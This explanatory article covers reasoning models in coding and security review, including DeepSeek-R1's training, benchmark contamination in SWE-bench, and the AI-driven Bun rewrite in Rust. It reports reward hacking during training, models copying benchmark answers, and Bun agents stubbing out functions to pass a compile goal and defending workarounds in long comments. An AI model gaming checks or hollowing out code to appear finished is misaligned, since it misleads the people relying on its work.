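# Reasoning models in automated software development and security review

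## What reasoning models are and how software is checked for security

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, and some model developers publish it in full while others publish only a summary. Programmers now use reasoning models to write code, review other people's code and look for security flaws in programs already in use. The results depend partly on the models and partly on the checks that a change to a program has to pass, whether a person or a model wrote it.

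### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model receives and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as whole numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding tool, describes how software turns the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

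Most language models are transformers, networks made of layers that each process the previous layer's output. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps the model can carry out for a single token when each step depends on the one before. For example, a model asked for the final value of a variable that a program changes forty times would have to work through all forty changes in one pass through the layers to answer immediately. If it writes down the value after each change, each pass only has to apply one change to the last value written.

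*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation for why written steps help. Assuming some well-known conjectures in complexity theory, it proves that a transformer's depth limits how many serial computations it can do when it answers directly, and that writing T steps raises the limit to T. The paper's experiments agree with the proof. Without written steps, transformers needed to be very deep to do the serial tasks or could not do them at all.

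The number of intermediate steps a model writes also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that these steps add little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but add more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

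These results concern what a transformer could compute, and a particular model may not use that capacity well. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some direct evidence that written tokens store intermediate values much as variables do in a program, though its experiments covered only one small model and two artificial tasks. OpenAI has studied the separate question of whether reviewers can rely on a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer.

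### Prompting, training and effort

Researchers first got models to write out reasoning steps by prompting them to. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The prompt can contain a few worked examples, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, whose pattern the model continues, or it can contain only an instruction to think step by step. The worked examples alone raised scores in mathematics and logic. But prompting doesn't change the model itself, so a user who doesn't ask for the steps may get an answer without them.

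Developers train reasoning models to write out their steps without being asked. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that rewards for the outcome were enough to make models backtrack, question their own work and explore other routes to a solution. *SmartThinker* (March 2026) describes reasoning models as a mature approach among both open and commercial developers.

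Users can no longer turn off reasoning in the newest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reasons at every setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off. These are also the leading models as of December 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026).

Users can still choose the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide lists up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though a model may not support them all. A model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Users of OpenAI's programming interface do not see these tokens but pay for them as output, and they can pay without getting a visible answer if a request reaches its token limit too early. The guide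 lists security and code review among the uses for "xhigh", the second-highest level, but recommends that level only where tests show a benefit worth the extra time and money.

Anthropic's *Effort* reports that most of Fable 5.2's capability gains come at or below "high", the middle of its five effort levels, and that gains above that are uneven. The guide describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget.

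The effort setting also affects more than the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, at higher effort the model reads more files, verifies more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. So if an agent writes safer code at a higher setting, the cause may be the longer reasoning or the extra test runs. Comparing settings alone cannot separate the two effects.

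### One bug fix, from request to merge

A coding agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit them, run tests and try again. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, provides the tools and runs the loop. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples of harnesses. Bolin explains that when the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user that contains no tool request.

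Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a developer asks a model to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it requests the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source file and requests another test run, and all three tests pass. On the last turn, it reports the fix in a short message.

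A developer may or may not supervise a coding agent as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode in which the developer approves each file edit and command. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in a mode where a second program, a classifier, screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. A model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. As a long session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed early instructions, including security rules. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

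So far the fix exists only in the developer's working copy. To get it into the product, the developer (or the agent, if asked) saves it on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change held for review before it is merged, or added to the main version. It brings together the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A reviewer reads the edit to auth.ts and may ask for something different, and the developer updates the proposal. Many projects block the merge until at least one other person has approved the change and the required checks have passed; Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists both among the common rules. Once the change is merged, users get it with the next release.

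In this example, the test results were the agent's main evidence that its edit was right. If the edit had also opened a security hole that no test covered, the run would have ended the same way, with three tests passing and a message that the bug was fixed.

### Code that works and is still vulnerable

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. It can sit in code that does everything its users ask. Take an online shop where staff type in a customer's surname to see that customer's orders. The program builds a command in SQL, the language of most databases, by gluing the surname into it:

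```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
run(query)
```

A functional test checks that code does what was asked. For this page, one test might enter "Smith" and expect Smith's orders, and another might enter a name that no customer has and expect an empty list. The page passes both, but entering "O'Reilly" exposes a flaw. In SQL the apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the database treats "O" as the surname and "Reilly" as part of the command. This causes only an error message, but someone who carefully chose the text after the apostrophe could rewrite the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on this flaw, lists consequences that include reading or deleting other people's data and getting past a password check.

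The repair is short:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
run(query, surname)
```

This is a parameterised query, the first defence recommended in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The developer fixes the whole command in advance and passes the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains. Deleting apostrophes from the input would be a worse repair because, as MITRE points out, it might lower the risk but would leave the program with the wrong name for the customer. For "Smith", the vulnerable and repaired versions return the same orders, so a functional test that uses such names cannot distinguish them.

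MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes the CWE, a catalogue of kinds of software weakness. This flaw, SQL injection, is number 89. The CVE is a register of individual known vulnerabilities. If one version of a shop program contained the line above, that instance could have its own CVE number, linked to CWE-89. The earliest article that MITRE cites on SQL injection dates from 1998. The flaw is still common, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third a year earlier. MITRE compiled that list from the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

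### What the other checks catch

A security test checks that the code blocks a particular misuse. For the shop, a test would enter a surname with an apostrophe and more text, then confirm that the page shows nobody else's orders, a check the vulnerable version fails. The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the misuse first. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, depends less on anticipating specific misuses, but MITRE rates this kind of automated testing as only moderately effective against SQL injection.

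Static analysis checks code against rules without running it, often by following untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Here the tool would trace the surname from the web form to the database command and issue a warning. It can also report a flaw that does not exist, which is called a false positive. For example, if another page looks up orders by number and first converts the input to a whole number, no apostrophe can get through, but a tool that does not recognise the conversion will still issue a warning. The tool can also miss a real flaw, for instance when the command goes through an outside library whose code is not available to it.

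Human reviewers catch some of the flaws that the rules miss. The repaired query is safe from SQL injection, but if the page doesn't check who is making the request, any customer with a login might be able to read everyone's orders. To spot this flaw, a reviewer has to know who should be allowed to see which orders. MITRE rates manual source code review as highly effective, but notes that reviewers may run out of time before they have covered everything.

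Reasoning traces give reviewers more evidence but take time to read. In *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models*, Treude and Kula (2025) asked two early reasoning models whether a short C program had security vulnerabilities. In the program, a number could grow past its maximum and wrap around, so a loop might never end. The trace from OpenAI's o1 listed the overflow and the endless loop as risks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also identified faulty code, including the overflow, but treated it as ordinary bugs and concluded that the snippet had no obvious classic vulnerability. A developer who read only that conclusion might have thought the code was safe, while the trace would have shown why that was wrong. This is a single example with models long since replaced, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur. Treude and Kula's broader concern is that few engineers have time to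 read every trace in full.

Some flaws get past all of this. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) advise dealing with security early because that generally costs less. They also expect vulnerabilities to remain in released software and ask organisations to find and fix them. This work begins with triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. If an outsider reported the flaw in the surname page, someone would first try to reproduce it on a test copy. The flaw would be more serious if anyone on the internet could reach the page than if only staff could. The repair would then go through a pull request like any other change, and customers would stay exposed until they installed the new release.

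### Who does which job

The developer writes the change, or instructs an agent to write it, and usually supplies the functional tests. The reviewer reads the pull request and approves it or sends it back. Booth and colleagues suggest that the owner of a piece of code should approve every change that others make to it. Security engineers choose and run the analysis tools, write security tests and triage reports. An open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse, has a maintainer who is responsible for it, including what is merged and how flaws are fixed. These jobs belong to different people in a large company, but one volunteer may do all of them in a small open-source project.

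## DeepSeek-R1: how training a model to reason changed its coding

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had already released o1 but had not published how it trained the model. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek had also made a non-reasoning model, V3, from the same base, so comparing the two models' coding scores gives a rough idea of what the new training changed.

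### R1-Zero and rewards that a program can check

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained only to predict the next token. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Its training text was 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that the text included a good deal of worked reasoning. So the base model could produce plausible attempts from the start, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely.

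Developers usually follow this first training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped that step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues suspected that imitation would limit the model, because people's worked answers often leave out checking and reconsideration. They prompted the model to give a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and set no conditions on what the reasoning contained.

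The rewards came from rules that a program could check. It compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran the model's code against prepared tests. A format reward of equal weight encouraged the model to keep its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to score these tasks because, in its experience, a model in long training learns to raise such a network's score without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

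The coding data consisted of about 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing problems taken from real GitHub issues. For a contest problem, the model had to write a program that passed hidden tests of correctness and speed. For a bug-fixing problem, it received a description of the issue, the faulty code and a set of tests, at least some of which the code failed. Its corrected version had to pass them all.

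### Scoring attempts against each other

DeepSeek's training method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's reward is compared with the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

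Suppose the model makes four attempts at a contest problem and only the first passes the hidden tests. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the passing attempt more likely and the other three less likely.

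If three of the four attempts had passed, each pass would have an advantage of only +0.58 and the single failure would have −1.73. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

The advantage enters the training objective like this, for each attempt:

```
min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL
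```

The ratio is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip limits how much one update can gain from a single attempt by removing any further gain once the probability has moved far enough in the right direction. The KL term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

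An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO does not need this second model, so it uses less memory and computing time.

The advantage applies to an attempt as a whole. If the model makes a mistake halfway through, catches it and ends with working code, the mistake and the correction both become more likely. This may be part of why self-correction became so common in R1-Zero's traces. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000.

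Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer without any reward for length. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the growth depended on the higher limit.

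### The stages that made R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its training also concentrated on subjects with checkable answers, and it did less well at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the stages in order.

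DeepSeek began by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct attempts in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero did. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects DeepSeek's design choices more than any human-like intelligence. The warning also applies to a programmer reading R1's trace, since its careful tone comes partly from this fine-tuning.

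The next stage used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, as in R1-Zero's training, and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the more readable output.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate many attempts and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 other examples, including some on program repair and web development, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.

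The last stage was reinforcement learning on a wider mix of tasks. Rules still determined the reward for reasoning tasks, while neural networks scored general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these networks only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had seen reward hacking when it used them for longer. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

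Guo and colleagues estimate that developing DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000, excluding the cost of training its base model. The estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for each processor.

### Large gains in contests, small gains in repositories

The paper's results for V3, R1-Zero and R1 show where the training helped:

| Benchmark | Task | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Contest problems, % solved | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
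| Codeforces | Contests, rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues in Python projects, % resolved | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages, % correct | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1 scored almost 30 percentage points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench. On Codeforces, V3 was rated higher than 58.7% of human competitors, and R1 higher than 96.3%. The later training stages mattered most for the harder problems. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but R1 improved on its score from 59% to 83% on medium problems and from 17% to 34% on hard ones.

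The gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the model must repair an existing project, was only 7 points. R1-Zero barely beat V3 there and did far worse than V3 on Aider Polyglot. The Aider score recovered mostly in the later stages. It rose from 25.6% to 44.8% when DeepSeek added the large fine-tuning set, and Guo and colleagues attribute that rise to the set's software engineering and general examples.

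R1's gains on repository tasks were small because DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, which take a long time to evaluate and so slow training. The contest problems in its training data, however, closely resembled the contest benchmarks. R1 also could not use tools, and DeepSeek ran SWE-bench with a fixed procedure called Agentless, so the result does not show how R1 would have done as a coding agent.

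V3 is not a perfect control, because DeepSeek had given it supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning of its own. The table compares two ways of training the same base model, so it does not isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

R1 also writes much more than V3, but a result from mathematics suggests that the extra tokens alone don't explain its advantage. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a model can correct its earlier steps within one long trace.

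### What a reward from tests leaves out

A reward based on functional tests is the same for any two programs that pass the same tests. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the online shop's surname search, two with the SQL injection flaw and two with a parameterised query. If the tests use only names like "Smith", all four attempts get a reward of 1 and all four advantages are zero, so training does not favour the safe versions. If one of the safe attempts fails a test for an unrelated reason, its advantage is −1.73 and each vulnerable attempt gets +0.58, so training makes the vulnerable code more likely.

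This is an inference from how the reward works. In their safety tests, Guo and colleagues checked whether R1 gives harmful answers, but they did not measure how secure its code was. SusVibes, a later benchmark, directly tests whether working code is also secure.

Functional tests can catch some vulnerabilities by accident. A test with the name "O'Reilly" would make the vulnerable page fail. DeepSeek's tests included awkward inputs, but they targeted other kinds of mistake. For 7,655 contest problems, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test inputs, and prompted it for inputs large or hostile enough to make bad solutions run out of time. DeepSeek discarded tests that rejected correct solutions and selected ones that exposed incorrect solutions. Contest programs normally don't handle customers, passwords or private records, so passing these tests is little evidence that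 a solution would protect them.

Tests also don't measure whether other people can read and maintain the code. This matters more in a project that maintainers will change for years than in a contest, where nobody maintains the program afterwards.

### How SWE-bench stopped being useful

R1's scores are now mainly of historical interest. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 48.9% OpenAI had reported for o1. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

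The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each problem is a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. It does not see the tests, which check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

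That review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would have trouble scoring much above 84%.

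OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The parameter and the software version that introduced it both appeared in the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

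SWE-Bench Pro was also useful only briefly. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken", which also included tasks that were too easy to pass.

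If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. Weak tests that let incomplete fixes through probably account for some of those points, and copying may account for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Models have largely solved both benchmarks, but their final scores overstate some abilities and understate others.

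### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Even a sound set of tests only checks what a program does. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review the code in 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

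The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, which shows how much reviewers differ. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

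The reasons included wordiness, ignoring the project's conventions, breaking other code, and failing to fix the issue properly despite passing the tests. Claude 4 Opus improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by passing tests that the older model had failed, but those changes still fell short on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers normally revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 50% figure may not hold for models from late 2026.

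FrontierCode is a benchmark designed to reflect maintainers' judgement. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the field. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept into their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the scoring. Each attempt is marked against a weighted list of criteria, and failing any essential criterion reduces the mark to zero. The main score averages five attempts at each of 100 tasks and counts runs that looked up solutions online as zero.

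OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports scores on FrontierCode 1.1 and two other newer benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% |

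The models still have room to improve on these benchmarks, though their DeepSWE scores are close together. The FrontierCode figures are average scores, so 53.3% does not mean that maintainers would merge about half of Astra's changes. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an added instruction to follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". This makes its score harder to compare with the others, though any developer could give the same instruction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and FrontierCode is now at version 2.0.

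### How long a task can a model finish?

METR also measures coding ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It gives the same tasks to models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

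By this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. In April 2026, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

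Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. The tasks in the original study took people at most eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set in January, but it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. With so few failures, a small change in the set of tasks can shift the estimate a lot. The tasks are also self-contained, unlike large real projects such as the 2026 rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript.

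*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without a chain of thought and estimated that its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This cannot be compared directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because both the model and the tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that long tasks still depend heavily on written reasoning.

Even so, the result was higher than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in sequence, where writing the steps down should help most.

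## The Bun rewrite: a million lines written and reviewed by models

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for release. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner spent about a year writing the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate the Zig code into Rust, whose compiler checks much of the memory management. The work took 11 days from start to merge.

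Most of what follows comes from Sumner's own account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published on 8 July. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Bun. He therefore had reasons to make the port look good, but Bun's commits and pull requests are public, so outsiders can check much of his account.

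### Why Sumner wanted Rust

JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Zig leaves that to the programmer, and Bun has to combine the two. Many of the bugs on its lists came from this combination. Some were memory leaks, where a program never releases memory. Others were use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, or double-frees, where it releases the same memory twice. Use-after-free bugs and double-frees can crash a program and may also be vulnerabilities. The team already ran a memory checker on every commit and fuzzed Bun continuously, but both methods find a bug only after someone has written it.

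Sumner considered a strict style guide, but reviewers would have had to enforce it. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler often rejects these mistakes, and Rust runs a value's clean-up code automatically once the value goes out of use. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that rewriting it in Rust would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. He says the team would never have done that.

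He decided early on that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. They would also translate mechanically, keeping the structure of the Zig code even where a Rust programmer would have written something different. The team could tidy up the Rust code later.

Bun's tests were already in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. The tests gave the agents a detailed description of what the new program had to do, which most rewrites lack.

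### From a porting guide to a passing test suite

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Gergely puts the guide's length at about 600 lines in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. One rule barred Rust's standard file and network modules, because Bun handles those operations its own way.

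Rust also requires code to establish how long each piece of memory must last, which the Zig code mostly left unstated. Agents traced every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal before the result was recorded in a table. Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest.

The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and one of them ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes. Another brought set-aside changes back, and an agent then ran a command that discards changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid such commands and split the work across four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each and about 64 in total at peak. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents checked every line before it was saved to the project,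 but Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet" at the end of this stage.

In the next stage, agents worked through compiler errors as a list of jobs. Sumner wanted to split the code into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, but parts of the old code depended on each other in circles. Untangling them exposed about 16,000 errors. A script ran the compiler, grouped the errors by crate and file, and distributed them to agents. For each crate, one agent fixed the errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections. Gergely estimates that this took about 12 hours, much of it while Sumner and his team slept. Compiler errors suit this kind of work because each one shows where a fault is and what it is, and running the compiler again shows whether it has been fixed.

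The program compiled but crashed as soon as it ran, so the agents first fixed crashes in the basic commands and then worked through failing tests, about 100 test files at a time. Some tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times. Once the tests ran on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor, and Sumner merged the port.

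The change added 1,009,272 lines. On Debian Linux, the test suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.39 million individual checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The models generated 690 million output tokens before the merge, or roughly 680 for every line added. A line of code is usually a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have been something other than the final code, such as reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts. The total cost would have been about $165,000 at list prices, though Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that people at Anthropic don't have to pay for their tokens.

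### Reviewers that did not see the author's reasoning

Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewers, also Claude, working in separate context windows. Reviewers received the change but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong and look for the reasons. No agent both wrote and reviewed code. In the three-file trial, the reviewers also compared the Rust with the original Zig and checked it against the two guides.

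Sumner says he separates writing from review because people who write code want to merge it, and he sees the same bias in Claude. Withholding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer may also help, because a trace that explains at length why a shortcut is safe could persuade the second model as it did the first.

One bug that the reviewers caught was in code that starts other programs. Simplified, the line and its correction were:

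```
pipe.close(on_pipe_close)               // as first written
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)    // after review
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`, which owns memory and frees it automatically at the end of the block. The first line calls libuv, a C library, to close the pipe. libuv finishes closing it slightly later, then calls `on_pipe_close`, which also frees the memory. Without `Box::leak`, Rust would already have freed the memory by then, so libuv would be using freed memory and `on_pipe_close` would free it a second time. `Box::leak` prevents the automatic free, so only `on_pipe_close` frees the memory.

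The faulty version compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with a memory address. It contained a use-after-free and a double-free, the kinds of bugs Sumner had chosen Rust to avoid. About a fifth of Bun is C++, and it relies on several C and C++ libraries, so there are many places where the compiler cannot catch these bugs.

Sumner presents this as one of three examples out of many. He doesn't say how many bugs the reviewers caught or how many false positives they raised, and he didn't compare them with reviewers that could read the author's reasoning. The examples show that a second instance can find real bugs that the compiler misses, but not how much hiding the reasoning helped beyond checking the code again. The instances that wrote and reviewed the code were also all Claude, so they could share a misunderstanding of either language.

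### Functions that did nothing

Sumner's instruction to get all the crates to compile led to another false start. Some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do what the functions were meant to do. This met the instruction as written but left parts of Bun missing. It resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw in training, except that here the agents exploited a badly worded goal.

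The agents had also begun writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that both problems stopped within a few hours. Because the rule relied on the agents explaining themselves, a stub with a short comment or none could still get past it, and then only a test would reveal the missing work.

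At least one placeholder survived. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the port set the size of the list's overflow blocks to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. The Zig version had used 2,048 or more. The smaller size cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects reached the lower limit. It also exposed a mistake, copied from the Zig code, that made Bun write one position past the end of a block. Rust crashed the program at that point, which is usually safer than silently overwriting memory. The Zig version for Linux and macOS had no such check.

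### A regression that looked like a correct translation

The undersized block was one of 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Sumner reported in July that the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In a simplified form, one of them was:

```
assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)           // Zig
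debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

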